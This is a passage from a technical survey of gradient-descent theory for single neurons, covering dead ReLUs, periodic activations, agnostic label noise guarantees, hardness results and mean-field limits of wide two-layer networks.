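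For example, with four inputs and starting weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, all four signs are −1 and the teacher's weights are all −0.5. A student that starts at (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.6) ends at (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, −0.5), with a loss of 1/16. A neuron that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1/8, so training achieves only half of the possible improvement.

The adversary in this theorem chooses the inputs after seeing the initialization scheme, but before the scheme draws any weights. This order hardly matters for the usual symmetric schemes, since either choice of signs works equally well and one set of inputs makes training fail under all of them. The failure also doesn't require the weights to be independent. For any fixed starting weights, random signs leave fewer than d/4 of the weights stuck with probability at most exp(−d/8). The same bound holds on average over the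 scheme's draws, so at least one choice of signs must satisfy it.

Training can succeed from a start that depends on the data. On these inputs, Soltanolkotabi's start at exactly zero works with the ReLU's slope there set to 1. The average of yx is v/d, so the first step activates every input, and the student goes on to reach the teacher. With a leaky ReLU, training succeeds from any start.

Yehudai and Shamir attribute the failure to inputs that lie at a few well-separated points, and note that it persists if a narrow cloud of inputs replaces each point. With Gaussian inputs, by contrast, other inputs can move the weights until the neuron becomes active on an input where it was inactive.

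Random inputs can cause the same problem if they have many more components than there are examples, because they are then nearly perpendicular to each other. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* studies n such examples when the number of components is at least a constant times n². If every example starts active with a small output, gradient descent very probably fits all the positive labels. But a random start leaves about half the examples inactive, and in simulations the inactive ones with positive labels stayed inactive. With 20 positive labels, the chance that all 20 start active is about one in a million.

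### An activation that hides the teacher

Gaussian inputs have no such gaps, but gradient descent can still fail on them if the activation oscillates quickly. Take σ(z) = sin(ωz)/ω, whose slope is always between −1 and 1. For Gaussian inputs, the average of sin(u·x)x is u e^(−‖u‖²/2), so the part of the population gradient that depends on the teacher is

−½[(v + w)e^(−ω²‖v + w‖²/2) + (v − w)e^(−ω²‖v − w‖²/2)].

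If both weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, this reduces to −v e^(−ω²). With d = 100 inputs and ω = √d, its length is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The gradient is practically the same whatever the direction of the teacher's weight vector, so gradient descent can't find that direction.

Yehudai and Shamir based their argument on a 2018 theorem by Shamir about periodic functions. Shamir also proved that even exponentially small noise makes the path of any gradient method independent of the teacher for a number of steps exponential in d.

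Yehudai and Shamir state the result for every periodic activation with a slope of at most 1 and a teacher of length 1, but the sine with ω = 1 is an exception. At w = 0 its gradient is −0.61v, so the first step goes straight towards the teacher. The result requires an activation that oscillates quickly compared with the spread of the weighted sums. Such a sine would be wrongly classified as easy from its information exponent alone, which is 1 for every ω, because its linear coefficient is e^(−ω²/2), or e^(−d/2) when ω = √d.

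The activation only needs to be periodic over the range where nearly all the weighted sums fall. A finite sum of ReLUs with different biases can be periodic over that range, so a ReLU network can represent a target that gradient descent cannot practically find. Yehudai and Shamir exclude such activations from their convergence proofs by requiring the activation never to decrease.

### How a bias changes the geometry

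Without a bias, the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive inputs passes through the origin. If the inputs surround the origin, some always activate the student, and some activate both student and teacher unless their weight vectors point in exactly opposite directions.

A bias b moves this boundary to a distance of

k = −b/‖w‖

from the origin, measured in the direction of w. Researchers call k the position of the neuron's kink. If all the inputs lie within a distance c of the origin and k is at least c, no input activates the neuron. Such a neuron is dead: its output is always 0 and its gradient is zero. Two living neurons can also have no active inputs in common, even if they don't point in opposite directions.

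Treating the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1 doesn't restore the earlier guarantees. The extended inputs (x, 1) all lie on the hyperplane where the last coordinate is 1, but the proofs for neurons without a bias require inputs in every direction around the origin.

Vardi and colleagues located all the points where the gradient is zero, for inputs that fill a ball of radius c with a density of at least some positive constant. Apart from the origin, where the loss isn't differentiable, there are three kinds:

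- the teacher's own weights and bias;
- nonzero weights with k ≥ c;
- zero weights with a negative bias.

The last two make up the dead region, where the loss equals F(0), the loss of a neuron with zero weights and bias. Multiplying the weights and the bias by the same positive number doesn't move the kink, so the dead region is a cone. For a single input ranging from −1 to 1, it is the set where b ≤ −|w|, a quarter of the plane. Without a bias, the only bad point under similar assumptions is the origin, which a random start almost never hits.

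Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so the gradient in the corresponding region is tiny instead of zero. With k = 5, only about one input in 3.5 million activates the neuron. Vardi and colleagues point out that points in this region behave like dead ones on a computer with finite precision.

### Neurons that start dead and neurons that die

A student can start in the dead region. Suppose initialization draws each of the d weights and the bias uniformly between −1 and 1, and the inputs fill a ball of radius ε. The weighted sum without the bias is then at most ε√d, so any bias below −ε√d leaves the neuron dead. Vardi and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least ½ − ε√d, gradient descent never changes the weights or bias. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, that probability is at least 49%. This failure requires inputs much smaller than the bias, so rescaling the inputs or starting with a zero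 bias prevents it.

Starting the bias at zero doesn't always help, though. In a second counterexample, the inputs fill a ball of radius r, and the teacher has weights of length 1 and a bias of −(r − r/(2d²)), so it is active only on a tiny cap at the edge of the ball. A student with a zero bias and a random direction is active on half of the ball, and with probability close to ½ that half misses the cap. In that case, every input that activates the student has the label 0.

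Gradient flow lowers the student's outputs on those inputs by shortening its weight vector and making its bias negative. The weight vector keeps its direction because the active inputs carry no information about the teacher. The kink moves outwards until it reaches the edge of the data.

The same thing happens with a single input spread evenly between −1 and 1. Let the teacher have weight 1 and bias −0.5, so that it is active above 0.5, and let the student start with weight −1 and bias 0, so that it is active below 0. Along gradient flow, the kink position follows

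dk/dt = (1 − k)²(k² + 2k + 3)/12,

which takes it from 0 towards 1 without ever quite reaching it. The student's weight and bias both approach −0.556. Its loss falls steadily from 0.094 to 0.010, which is F(0), so the training curve looks healthy while the neuron is dying.

A dead student's loss, F(0), may be very small. In the second counterexample, the teacher outputs 0 on almost every input, and Vardi and colleagues show that F(0) shrinks exponentially with d if r is fixed. With Gaussian inputs, a teacher with weights of length 1 and a bias of −3 gives F(0) = 0.0001. But the loss can be large if the inputs are concentrated where the teacher is active. Vardi and colleagues put half the inputs in that region and spread the other half over the rest of the ball, and the student still dies with probability close to ½.

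### Starts from which descent succeeds

Every bad point in this landscape has a loss of exactly F(0). Vardi and colleagues used this to prove that a student which starts with a lower loss reaches the teacher, provided that the step size is small enough, the inputs are bounded and no narrow slab contains too many of them. With the bias written as an extra weight, expanding the square gives

F(0) − F(w) = E[σ(w·x)σ(v·x)] − ½E[σ(w·x)²].

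If the left side is positive, the first average on the right must be positive too, so some inputs activate both neurons. If the loss is at least δ below F(0), the probability of such an input is at least δ/(C²‖w‖), where C is the largest length of an extended input. These shared inputs move the student towards the teacher. Small steps never raise the loss, so some inputs activate both neurons throughout training.

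Short starting weights make such a start likely. As the student's weight vector shrinks, the first average above shrinks in proportion to the vector's length and the second in proportion to the square of that length. Any student that shares active inputs with the teacher therefore has a loss below F(0) if its weights are short enough. Vardi and colleagues proved that a small random start with a zero bias succeeds with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as d grows. Their result allows the teacher's bias to be positive or slightly negative, but not so negative that the teacher is active only far from the origin.

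The proof shows where training ends, but the speed it guarantees is too low to be a useful estimate of how long training takes in practice. For two inputs spread evenly over a disc of radius √3, the theorem's constants allow about 10⁶⁶ steps for the squared distance to the teacher to fall by a factor of e.

A second theorem gives a rate that depends only on the inputs. It requires spherically symmetric inputs, a teacher with a nonnegative bias, and a student that starts with a nonnegative bias and within a distance of 1 from the teacher. The main difficulty in the proof is showing that the student's kink stays away from the edge of the data.

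Vardi and colleagues note that their first method also works without a bias, and that it then raises the probability of success from about ½ to nearly 1 for inputs that aren't spherically symmetric. The method extends to unbounded inputs with thin tails, including Gaussian inputs with a nonzero mean, a case Yehudai and Shamir had left open.

### Flat regions and the theorem of 1995

The 1995 theorem of Auer and colleagues on realizable labels doesn't rule out these failures, because it allows plateaus.

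In the example with one input, the dying student approaches (−0.556, −0.556), and the teacher is at (1, −0.5). On the straight line from the student to the teacher, the loss stays at 0.010 for 69% of the way and then falls to zero. No barrier separates the two points, but the gradient at the student's end doesn't indicate that the loss falls further on. Vardi and colleagues call the points of the dead region local minima because no nearby point has a lower loss. These minima differ from the enclosed basins that Auer and colleagues built from labels that no neuron can fit.

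### Experiments with one neuron

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, tested how often a single ReLU neuron finds its teacher. Their student computes

a · max(0, w·x + b) + c,

where the readout weight a multiplies the neuron's output and the offset c shifts it. Both are trainable, unlike in the models of Yehudai, Shamir and Vardi.

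They first assumed infinitely many Gaussian inputs and a readout with no offset and a weight that always has its best possible value. The loss then depends only on the angle between the student and the teacher and the position of the student's kink. It has no spurious minima, and every path leads to the teacher. If the starting angle is wide, however, the kink moves far from the origin before it returns. With a finite training set, it could move past the last input and never come back.

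Sandbrink and colleagues then used 10,000 Gaussian inputs and ordinary gradient flow on all the parameters. The teacher had no bias and a readout weight of 1. The student started with weights of length 0.1, a zero bias and a readout weight of 0.1 or −0.1, at 20 angles from 0 to 180 degrees. They repeated this with input dimensions of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

With the correct readout sign, success depended strongly on the starting angle. Students that started too far from the teacher's direction turned away from it, and their kinks left the range of the data. Some ended up dead, with no input activating them, while others were activated by every input and computed a linear function on the data. A neuron that every input activates still has a gradient, but it can remain trapped if its readout weight has the wrong sign for the remaining error.

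The offset c may explain some of these failures. Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers small initializations at angles of up to 135 degrees, but only for a student without an offset. If c first rises to the average label, the output becomes too high on every input with the label 0. If the inputs are Gaussian and the student's own output is still small, the bias then changes at a rate of about 0.2a cos θ. When the angle θ is above 90 degrees, this rate is negative, so the bias falls and the student starts becoming active on fewer inputs.

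With the wrong readout sign, no student succeeded from any angle. The gradient formulas explain why. Under gradient flow, a² and ‖w‖² + b² both change at the rate

−2a E[error × max(0, w·x + b)],

so the difference between them stays constant. Here it starts at zero, since 0.1² − 0.1² = 0. The readout weight could therefore reach zero only if the weights and the bias reached zero at the same moment. All their gradients also vanish at that point, and gradient flow can't get there in finite time. A negative readout weight therefore stays negative, and the student's output can only bend downwards where the teacher's bends upwards.

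This trap disappears when the readout weight always has its best value. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the best readout weight has the same sign as the teacher's whenever some inputs activate both neurons.

Sandbrink and colleagues also tried ordinary random starting weights. With these, the success rate rose slightly with the number of inputs. In two dimensions, students succeeded somewhat more often when the teacher was active on a larger share of the data.

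## Labels that no single neuron can fit, from 2020

The convergence proofs for ReLU neurons assume that a teacher neuron generates the labels, which is rarely true of real data. In 2020, Frei and colleagues proved a guarantee for gradient descent on the square loss when the labels are arbitrary.

### Three standards of success

The agnostic setting compares the trained neuron's loss with OPT, the loss of the best neuron, whose weights are v. We can think of the labels as the best neuron's outputs, some of which an adversary has changed. OPT then measures how much the adversary changed them. The table shows the loss that three common guarantees allow.

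| Guarantee | OPT = 0.01 | OPT = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT + ε, with ε = 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 10 × OPT | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| √OPT | 0.1 | 0.01 |

For comparison, a ReLU neuron with zero weights has a loss of about 0.25 if the inputs are Gaussian and v has length 1.

OPT + ε is the strongest guarantee, because more data and computing time can make ε as small as desired. At OPT = 0.01, the square root of OPT and a constant multiple of OPT both allow a loss of 0.1, but only because the constant is 10. With a constant of 2, the multiple would allow only 0.02. As the labels get cleaner and OPT approaches zero, the square-root guarantee eventually allows more loss than any constant multiple.

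### The guarantees of 2020

Frei and colleagues run gradient descent on a finite training set, starting from zero weights. They assume that the inputs and labels are bounded, and they proved three guarantees:

- If the activation is strictly increasing, like a sigmoid or a leaky ReLU, the loss reaches a constant times OPT, plus ε. This takes about 1/ε² examples.
- With a ReLU, the loss reaches a constant times √OPT, plus ε. This takes about 1/ε⁴ examples, and the inputs must also meet Yehudai and Shamir's condition on their density near the origin.
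- If the label noise averages to zero at every input, the loss reaches OPT + ε for both kinds of activation, with about 1/ε² examples. The ReLU again needs the density condition.

For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, 1/ε² is 10,000 examples and 1/ε⁴ is 100 million. The guarantees apply to the best step of training, which may not be the last, so the user has to find it by measuring the loss on fresh examples.

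The constant in front of OPT can be very large. For a strictly increasing activation, it is 12(L/γ)³ + 2, where L is the activation's largest slope and γ is its smallest slope at weighted sums up to twice the maximum input length. A logistic neuron with inputs of length at most 1 has L = 0.25 and γ = 0.105, which gives a constant of 164. If the inputs have length 10, as Gaussian inputs with 100 components typically do, the constant is about 2 × 10²⁵, which makes the guarantee useless.

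The ReLU guarantee also weakens as the input dimension d grows. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent*, point out that for Gaussian inputs it becomes √(d·OPT). When d is 100, this is below 0.25 only if OPT is less than about 0.0006.

### What the flat half of the ReLU costs

The proof resembles the one for GLMtron, the algorithm that leaves the slope out of the update. It tracks the squared distance from the student's weights w to the best weights v. Under gradient descent with small steps, this distance shrinks as long as the gradient has a positive inner product with w − v. That inner product is the sum of two averages,

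E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ′(w·x) (w − v)·x] + E[(σ(v·x) − y) σ′(w·x) (w − v)·x].

The first average is the same as with realizable labels and can't be negative. The second comes from the labels that v doesn't fit and can push the student away from v. If the noise averages to zero at every input, the second average is zero, which is why the third guarantee reaches OPT + ε.

With arbitrary labels, the first average has to outweigh the second. If the slope is always at least γ, the first average is at least

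γE[σ′(w·x)((w − v)·x)²].

The second average contains the product of v's error on the label and (w − v)·x. By Young's inequality, this product contributes at most half of the first average plus a constant times OPT. The student therefore keeps approaching v until the average squared difference between their outputs, weighted by the slope, is at most a constant times OPT. Since the slope is at least γ, the unweighted average is small too.

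This step fails for a ReLU because two very different weighted sums can give nearly the same output. Suppose the student's sum on some input is 0.1 and the best neuron's is −0.9, so their outputs are 0.1 and 0. If the adversary raises the label from 0 to 0.2, the student's output is too low, and the update raises its sum, moving it further from −0.9. With a leaky ReLU whose slope is ½ for negative sums, the best neuron outputs −0.45. Raising the label from there by the same 0.2 gives −0.25, which is still below the student's output, so the update lowers the student's sum toward −0.9.

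Frei and colleagues therefore use a weaker lower bound on the first average, the squared difference in outputs. They bound the second with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives a constant times ‖w − v‖√OPT. The distance ‖w − v‖ never exceeds 1 in their proof, so they replace it with 1, which leaves a constant times √OPT. They were unsure whether the square root came from a limit of gradient descent itself or only from their analysis.

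### Getting back to a constant times OPT

For Gaussian inputs, the square root comes from the analysis. Awasthi and colleagues keep the factor ‖w − v‖ and look only at inputs that activate both neurons. If enough inputs do, the first average is at least γ‖w − v‖², where γ is now a constant that depends on the inputs and on how much the two active regions overlap. The second is at least −2√OPT‖w − v‖. The student approaches v as long as

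‖w − v‖ > 2√OPT/γ.

When this stops, the squared distance is 4·OPT/γ². The difference between the two neurons' outputs depends on the squared distance, so the loss is a constant times OPT.

The constant is still not small. Without a bias, Gaussian inputs give γ = 0.4 when the angle between the neurons is 18 degrees. The student stops at a squared distance of at most 25·OPT, and its loss is at most 27·OPT. When OPT = 0.01, this bound is 0.27, slightly higher than the loss of a neuron with zero weights. The true loss may be much lower, but a constant-factor guarantee is informative only when some neuron fits the labels very well.

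Awasthi and colleagues prove their result for a ReLU with a bias, a case for which they knew of no earlier guarantee for any efficient algorithm. A bias makes it harder to show that the two neurons are active on some of the same inputs. Like Vardi and colleagues, they start the student with zero bias and a loss below that of a zero neuron, which ensures some overlap. The distance to v and the loss relative to v both keep falling from there, so the overlap persists. Their random start meets the condition with constant probability, and gradient descent needs a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The best neuron's bias must be at most a constant times the length of its weight vector. The result extends to other input distributions that are similarly spread out.

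In *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022) achieved error within a constant factor of OPT for neurons without a bias. Their result requires inputs with mean zero and equal variance in every direction, whose two-dimensional projections have thin tails, no sharp spikes and a positive density near the origin. Log-concave distributions with that mean and variance qualify, including the standard Gaussian.

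For a ReLU, they showed that every point where the gradient is zero is nearly optimal if the student's weight vector is within 90 degrees of v. Beyond 90 degrees, there may be zero-gradient points that are far from optimal, but a student whose weights start at zero avoids them. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d and only as a power of log(1/ε).

### A bad minimum for sigmoids

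For sigmoids, the loss has to be changed. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues proved that with Gaussian inputs, an arbitrarily small amount of corruption can create a local minimum with a loss of at least ½. Their construction uses the ramp activation, which equals z between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range.

A neuron with one Gaussian input illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the teacher is a ramp neuron with weight 1,000, and an adversary reverses the sign of every label whose input is within 0.002 of zero. This affects 0.16% of the examples, and the teacher's loss is only 0.0021. But a student with weight −1,000 fits all the reversed labels exactly. On every other input, its output is −1 instead of 1, or the reverse. Small changes to the weight don't affect these outputs because the neuron is saturated, so −1,000 is a local minimum, with a loss of almost 2.

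The basin around this minimum is extremely shallow, so a small penalty on long weight vectors removes it. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues add (ρ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, with ρ proportional to the cube of the corruption level. In the example, ρ = 10⁻⁸ is enough. The penalty then pulls the weight towards zero more strongly than the reversed labels pull it away, and the other 99.84% of the examples determine where it ends up.

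With this penalty, every point where the gradient vanishes has loss at most a constant times the corruption level. Gradient descent reaches such a point with about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can succeed with far fewer. This was the first efficient constant-factor guarantee for logistic neurons with Gaussian inputs.

### Sharpness

Other algorithms replace the square loss with the convex matching loss of Auer and colleagues. GLMtron's update follows the gradient of this loss. With arbitrary labels, the neuron that minimizes the matching loss may have a larger square loss than the best single neuron, and the question is how much larger.

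In the earlier example with two training inputs, 1 and −1, the square loss of a ReLU neuron has its global minimum of 0.0625 at w = 1 and a spurious minimum at w = −½. The matching loss has a single minimum, at w = ½, so minimizing it avoids the spurious minimum, but the square loss there is 0.125, twice OPT.

*Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* proves that this gap is at most a constant factor under weak assumptions. A loss is sharp around v if

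∇L(w)·(w − v) ≥ μ‖w − v‖²

for some positive constant μ. If v had generated the labels, the matching loss would be sharp throughout a ball of radius 2‖v‖ around the origin. Corrupting the labels changes the left side by at most about √OPT‖w − v‖. The loss therefore stays sharp except in a small region around v whose squared radius is proportional to OPT. Inside that region, the student's square loss is already at most a constant times OPT.

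Sharpness also makes training fast. The algorithm is SGD on the matching loss, with several fresh examples per step. Each step multiplies the squared distance to v by a constant below 1 and adds at most about OPT, so the number of steps grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

The inputs on which v's weighted sum is clearly positive must vary in every direction, and the probability of large inputs must fall faster than the inverse fourth power of their size. Earlier results required a density near the origin and exponentially thin tails. The new conditions allow some heavy-tailed distributions and some discrete ones, such as inputs whose components are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability.

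Convex losses also have a limit when the sigmoid is very steep. *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (2023) bounds the error of a sigmoid neuron trained on a convex loss by order B·OPT·log(1/OPT), where B is the maximum length of the weight vector and OPT is the best average absolute error. As the weights grow, a sigmoid approaches a step function, for which an earlier theorem shows that no convex substitute loss can guarantee better than order OPT·log(1/OPT), even for log-concave inputs.

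### SGD against GLMtron

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compares one-pass SGD with GLMtron, which also learns from inputs for which the neuron is inactive. In the main comparison, each input has a single nonzero component, equally likely to be 1 or −1.

When the noise has mean zero and the student starts close enough to the teacher relative to the noise, they proved that a well-tuned GLMtron does at least as well as a well-tuned SGD on every such problem, up to a constant factor. In simulations with 1,024 inputs, where they tuned the initial step size of both, GLMtron was no worse than SGD.

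Without noise, the difference is larger. Suppose the teacher's weights are (1, −1) and both of the student's weights start positive. SGD learns the first weight correctly. On the input (0, 1), the label is 0, so SGD shrinks the second weight towards zero. On (0, −1), the label is 1, but the student is inactive, so SGD makes no update. The student's weights end at (1, 0). GLMtron also updates on (0, −1), which moves the second weight past zero to −1. If the signs of the teacher's weights are random, SGD's expected loss is always at least half the loss of a zero neuron, while GLMtron's can become arbitrarily small.

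This comparison doesn't show that GLMtron is better in general, because it covers only these inputs. With Gaussian inputs, the weights don't train separately, and a ReLU student's weight vector can turn towards its teacher's.

Wu and colleagues also proved that, with arbitrary labels and symmetric inputs, GLMtron's loss is at most a constant times OPT, plus a term of order D/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of examples, and D is an effective dimension that mostly counts the directions in which the inputs vary substantially. D can be small even if the neuron has more inputs than there are examples.

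In *Provable training of a ReLU gate with an iterative non-gradient algorithm*, Karmakar and Mukherjee (2022) assume that an adversary changes some labels by at most θ, and they update the student only on examples with labels above θ. The teacher is therefore active on all of these examples, so the problem becomes a linear regression with some corrupted labels. From any start, the student ends close to the teacher, and the final distance is smaller when θ and the probability of corruption are smaller. In simulations, the algorithm behaved much like SGD, for which no such guarantee was known.

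### Why OPT + ε is out of reach

Better algorithms probably can't improve the error bound from a constant times OPT to OPT + ε. The evidence for this depends on the inputs and on what the algorithm is allowed to do.

| Inputs | Goal | Evidence that it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | OPT + ε with a ReLU | Statistical queries; learning sparse parities with noise |
| Any distribution | A constant times OPT, returning a neuron | NP-hardness |
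| Any distribution | A constant times OPT, returning any function | Statistical queries; refuting XOR formulas |

A statistical-query algorithm chooses functions of the input and label and receives only the average of each, with a small error. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent fits this model because the population gradient is a list of such averages. Lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms need no unproved assumption, but they don't cover algorithms that use individual examples in other ways.

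The argument from sparse parities covers every efficient algorithm but relies on a widely held belief. In the sparse parity problem, each input is 1 or −1, and each label is the product of a few unknown inputs, with some labels flipped at random. The task is to find those inputs. With 1,000 inputs, of which 10 matter, there are about 10²³ possible sets, and computer scientists believe that every algorithm needs a very long search. As Frei and colleagues recount, Goel and colleagues showed in 2019 that an efficient way to reach OPT + ε for a ReLU with Gaussian inputs would also solve this problem. The known lower bounds suggest that the time needed is d raised to a power that grows as ε shrinks.

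Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise*, proved that without assumptions on the inputs, no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best neuron's. The result covers ReLUs, sigmoids and many other activations, and it extends to all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that refuting XOR formulas is hard. It holds even if the algorithm may return any function instead of a neuron.

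The hardness result is consistent with the guarantee of Frei and colleagues for sigmoids with any bounded inputs. It rules out a constant that works at every scale, and their constant depends on the length of the inputs and grows without limit as the neuron saturates.

*SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) proves lower bounds showing that the problem remains hard for statistical-query algorithms even with a weaker adversary, which can corrupt only randomly selected labels.

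### Choosing which labels to see

A ReLU with a large negative bias is hard to learn for a simpler reason: most of its labels are 0. Let p be the fraction of inputs on which the best neuron is active. Even with clean labels, an algorithm needs roughly d informative examples to determine d weights, so it has to look at about d/p random examples.

*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, June 2026) showed that far fewer labels are needed if the algorithm can request the label of any input it chooses. For Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels, the paper's algorithm reaches a constant times OPT, plus ε, with about d + 1/p queries when p is larger than ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a neuron with 10,000 inputs, weights of length 1 and a bias of −3, p is 0.00135, so the algorithm would need about 10,700 queries, compared with about 7.4 million labels for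 random examples.

With clean labels, the algorithm tries random inputs until one has a positive label, which takes about 1/p attempts, and then queries nearby inputs, most of which are also active. With corrupted labels, a single positive label is unreliable, so the algorithm first treats the problem as classifying inputs as active or inactive, and finds a rough direction for the weights. Gradient steps then improve that direction, using queries at inputs where the gradient is strong enough to stand out from the noise.

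The algorithm must be able to query any input. If it can only choose from a pool of random inputs, it still needs about d/p labels, unless the pool is larger than any polynomial in d. Active inputs are rare in the pool, and the algorithm can't identify them without the weights. Queries don't avoid the hardness of reaching OPT + ε here, since the algorithm's guarantee is still a constant times OPT.

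### The target of a neuron inside a network

The agnostic setting seems closer to a real network than the teacher-student one, because a neuron inside a network rarely has a target it can fit alone. If a network adds up the outputs of its neurons, each neuron's target is the label minus the combined output of the others. This difference may not have the shape of a ReLU or a sigmoid.

The existing guarantees for gradient descent are often vacuous when no single neuron can fit the labels. For example, the inputs might be Gaussian and the labels equal to |v·x|, which is the sum of two ReLU neurons with weights v and −v. The best single ReLU neuron has weights v or −v and a loss of 0.25, so OPT is 0.25, while a neuron with zero weights has a loss of 0.5. A student that learns nothing therefore satisfies a guarantee of twice OPT, and the bound of 27·OPT for gradient descent on a ReLU neuron is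 much weaker than that.

OPT also changes during training. If another student neuron has already learned the weights −v, the remaining target is exactly ReLU(v·x), and OPT for the first neuron is zero. If the other neuron's weights are still changing, the target changes at every step, but the theorems assume a fixed distribution of labels. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) combines arbitrary labels with a shift in the input distribution, but not a shift caused by training other neurons.

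Even a perfect agnostic learner could find the wrong weights for a network. Suppose the label is the sum of two ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The best single neuron has a weight vector of length 1.51 midway between them, and its loss is 0.089. If two student neurons both reached this direction, they would have to turn 45 degrees away from it, one to each side, to fit the labels exactly. When both start with very small weights, each initially trains almost as if it were alone on the full labels, because their outputs hardly affect each other. This is consistent with the early stage that Li and colleagues describe, in which both students turn towards the midway direction. Once their outputs are large enough to change each other's targets, the theory of a single neuron with fixed labels no longer applies.

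## Very wide networks, where each neuron meets an average of the rest, from 2018

A neuron inside a network trains on an error that depends on all the other neurons, but in a very wide network the error hardly depends on any one of them. If the output is an average over 1,000 neurons, removing one changes it by about 0.1%. In 2018, four groups used this to describe a network with infinitely many neurons, in which each neuron trains as if alone, on an error that all of them share. This mean-field limit is the strongest case for treating a theory of one neuron as a theory of a network.

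### One neuron in a shared field

A two-layer network multiplies the output of each neuron by a readout weight and, in this theory, averages the results:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

Here N is the number of neurons and aᵢ is the readout weight of neuron i. Let r = y − f(x) be the residual, the part of the label that the network doesn't yet fit. Each neuron's gradient contains a factor of 1/N, so the theory multiplies the step size by N to keep the neurons moving at a normal speed. Under gradient flow, every neuron then follows the same two equations:

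da/dt = E[r σ(w·x)],

dw/dt = a E[r σ′(w·x) x].

The second is the familiar product of error, slope and input, multiplied by the readout weight. The other neurons appear only in r, which is the same for every neuron. Physicists call this kind of shared influence a field.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, treat the neurons as interacting particles. Writing φᵢ for aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) and expanding the square loss gives

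F = ½E[y²] − (1/N) Σ E[yφᵢ] + (1/(2N²)) Σ E[φᵢφⱼ].

The first sum pulls each neuron's output toward the labels. The second, over all pairs, pushes apart neurons whose outputs are similar. A neuron's interaction with itself is only one of the N terms that affect it, so the effect of that interaction vanishes as N goes to infinity.

A neuron trained alone stops growing when its output matches the label, because the error depends only on that neuron's output. In the mean-field limit, however, a neuron's readout weight keeps growing as long as the neuron's output correlates with the residual, and only the combined output of the network can remove that correlation. The convergence theorems for single neurons depend on the square loss of the neuron's own output, so they don't apply directly here.

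### A network that learns the absolute value

When the label is |x| and the only input is Gaussian with variance 1, a single ReLU neuron without a bias can't get below a loss of 0.25. Training can make a very wide network fit this label exactly, but only from some starting weights.

Suppose that the network starts with all its readout weights at zero, and that half of its neurons have w = 1 and the other half w = −1. By symmetry, its output is always A|x| for some number A, which starts at 0. The neurons with positive weights follow

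da/dt = ½(1 − A)w,

dw/dt = ½(1 − A)a,

and the others are their mirror images. The neurons affect each other only through A, which is half the average of aw over the neurons with positive weights. Training stops when A = 1, so each of these neurons must reach aw = 2. The equations also keep w² − a² at its starting value of 1, which leaves only one possible end point, a = 1.25 and w = 1.60. The loss falls from 0.5 to zero.

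If all the neurons instead start with w = 1, w² − a² stays at 1, so no weight can cross zero and the network never learns the negative inputs. Its loss ends at 0.25, the same as for a single neuron, no matter how many neurons it has.

### The distribution of neurons

With infinitely many neurons, a density ρ(a, w) takes the place of the list of weights. It gives the share of neurons near each combination of readout weight and input weights, and the output is the average of aσ(w·x) over this density. As the neurons move, the density obeys the transport equation

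∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρu),

where u is the velocity that the two one-neuron equations assign to each point. The same equation describes smoke in the wind: the amount of smoke in a region changes only when smoke drifts in or out. Here, though, the wind depends on where the smoke is, because u contains the residual and the residual depends on ρ.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved that one-pass SGD follows this equation as N grows. The initial weights and the training examples are random, but their randomness averages out, so the density evolves predictably. Any fixed number of neurons also become statistically independent, so knowing one neuron's weights gives no information about another's, even though they all depend on the same field. In the paper's experiments on images of handwritten digits, the histograms of the readout weights were nearly identical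 for 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons.

The density can be much simpler to describe than the individual weights. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same center but different spreads. A single neuron can't separate them, because it responds to only one direction, and the classes overlap along every direction. If the starting weights have no preferred direction, the density has none throughout training, so the network can be described by the distribution of its weight vectors' lengths. In a simulation with 40 inputs and 800 neurons, this distribution closely matched the predicted one.

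For this problem, with a piecewise linear sigmoid and fixed readout weights, they proved that SGD gets close to the lowest possible loss when d is large. The number of examples needed is proportional to d and doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

The same equation can also predict that training will fail. Mei and colleagues trained a network twice, using an activation that dips before it rises and starting from random weights that differed only in their typical size. One run ended with a low loss and the other with a high loss, as the equation predicted.

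### Which activations the proofs cover

Sigmoids fit the theory well because their outputs are bounded and their slopes change smoothly, while the ReLU is unbounded and has a kink. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, point out that because of this kink, gradient flow cannot even be defined in their framework. To avoid the problem, they replace each weight θ with θ|θ|, which leaves the set of possible networks unchanged but smooths the dependence on θ. They also fix the readout weights at 1 or −1. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, later strengthened the 2018 results for bounded activations.

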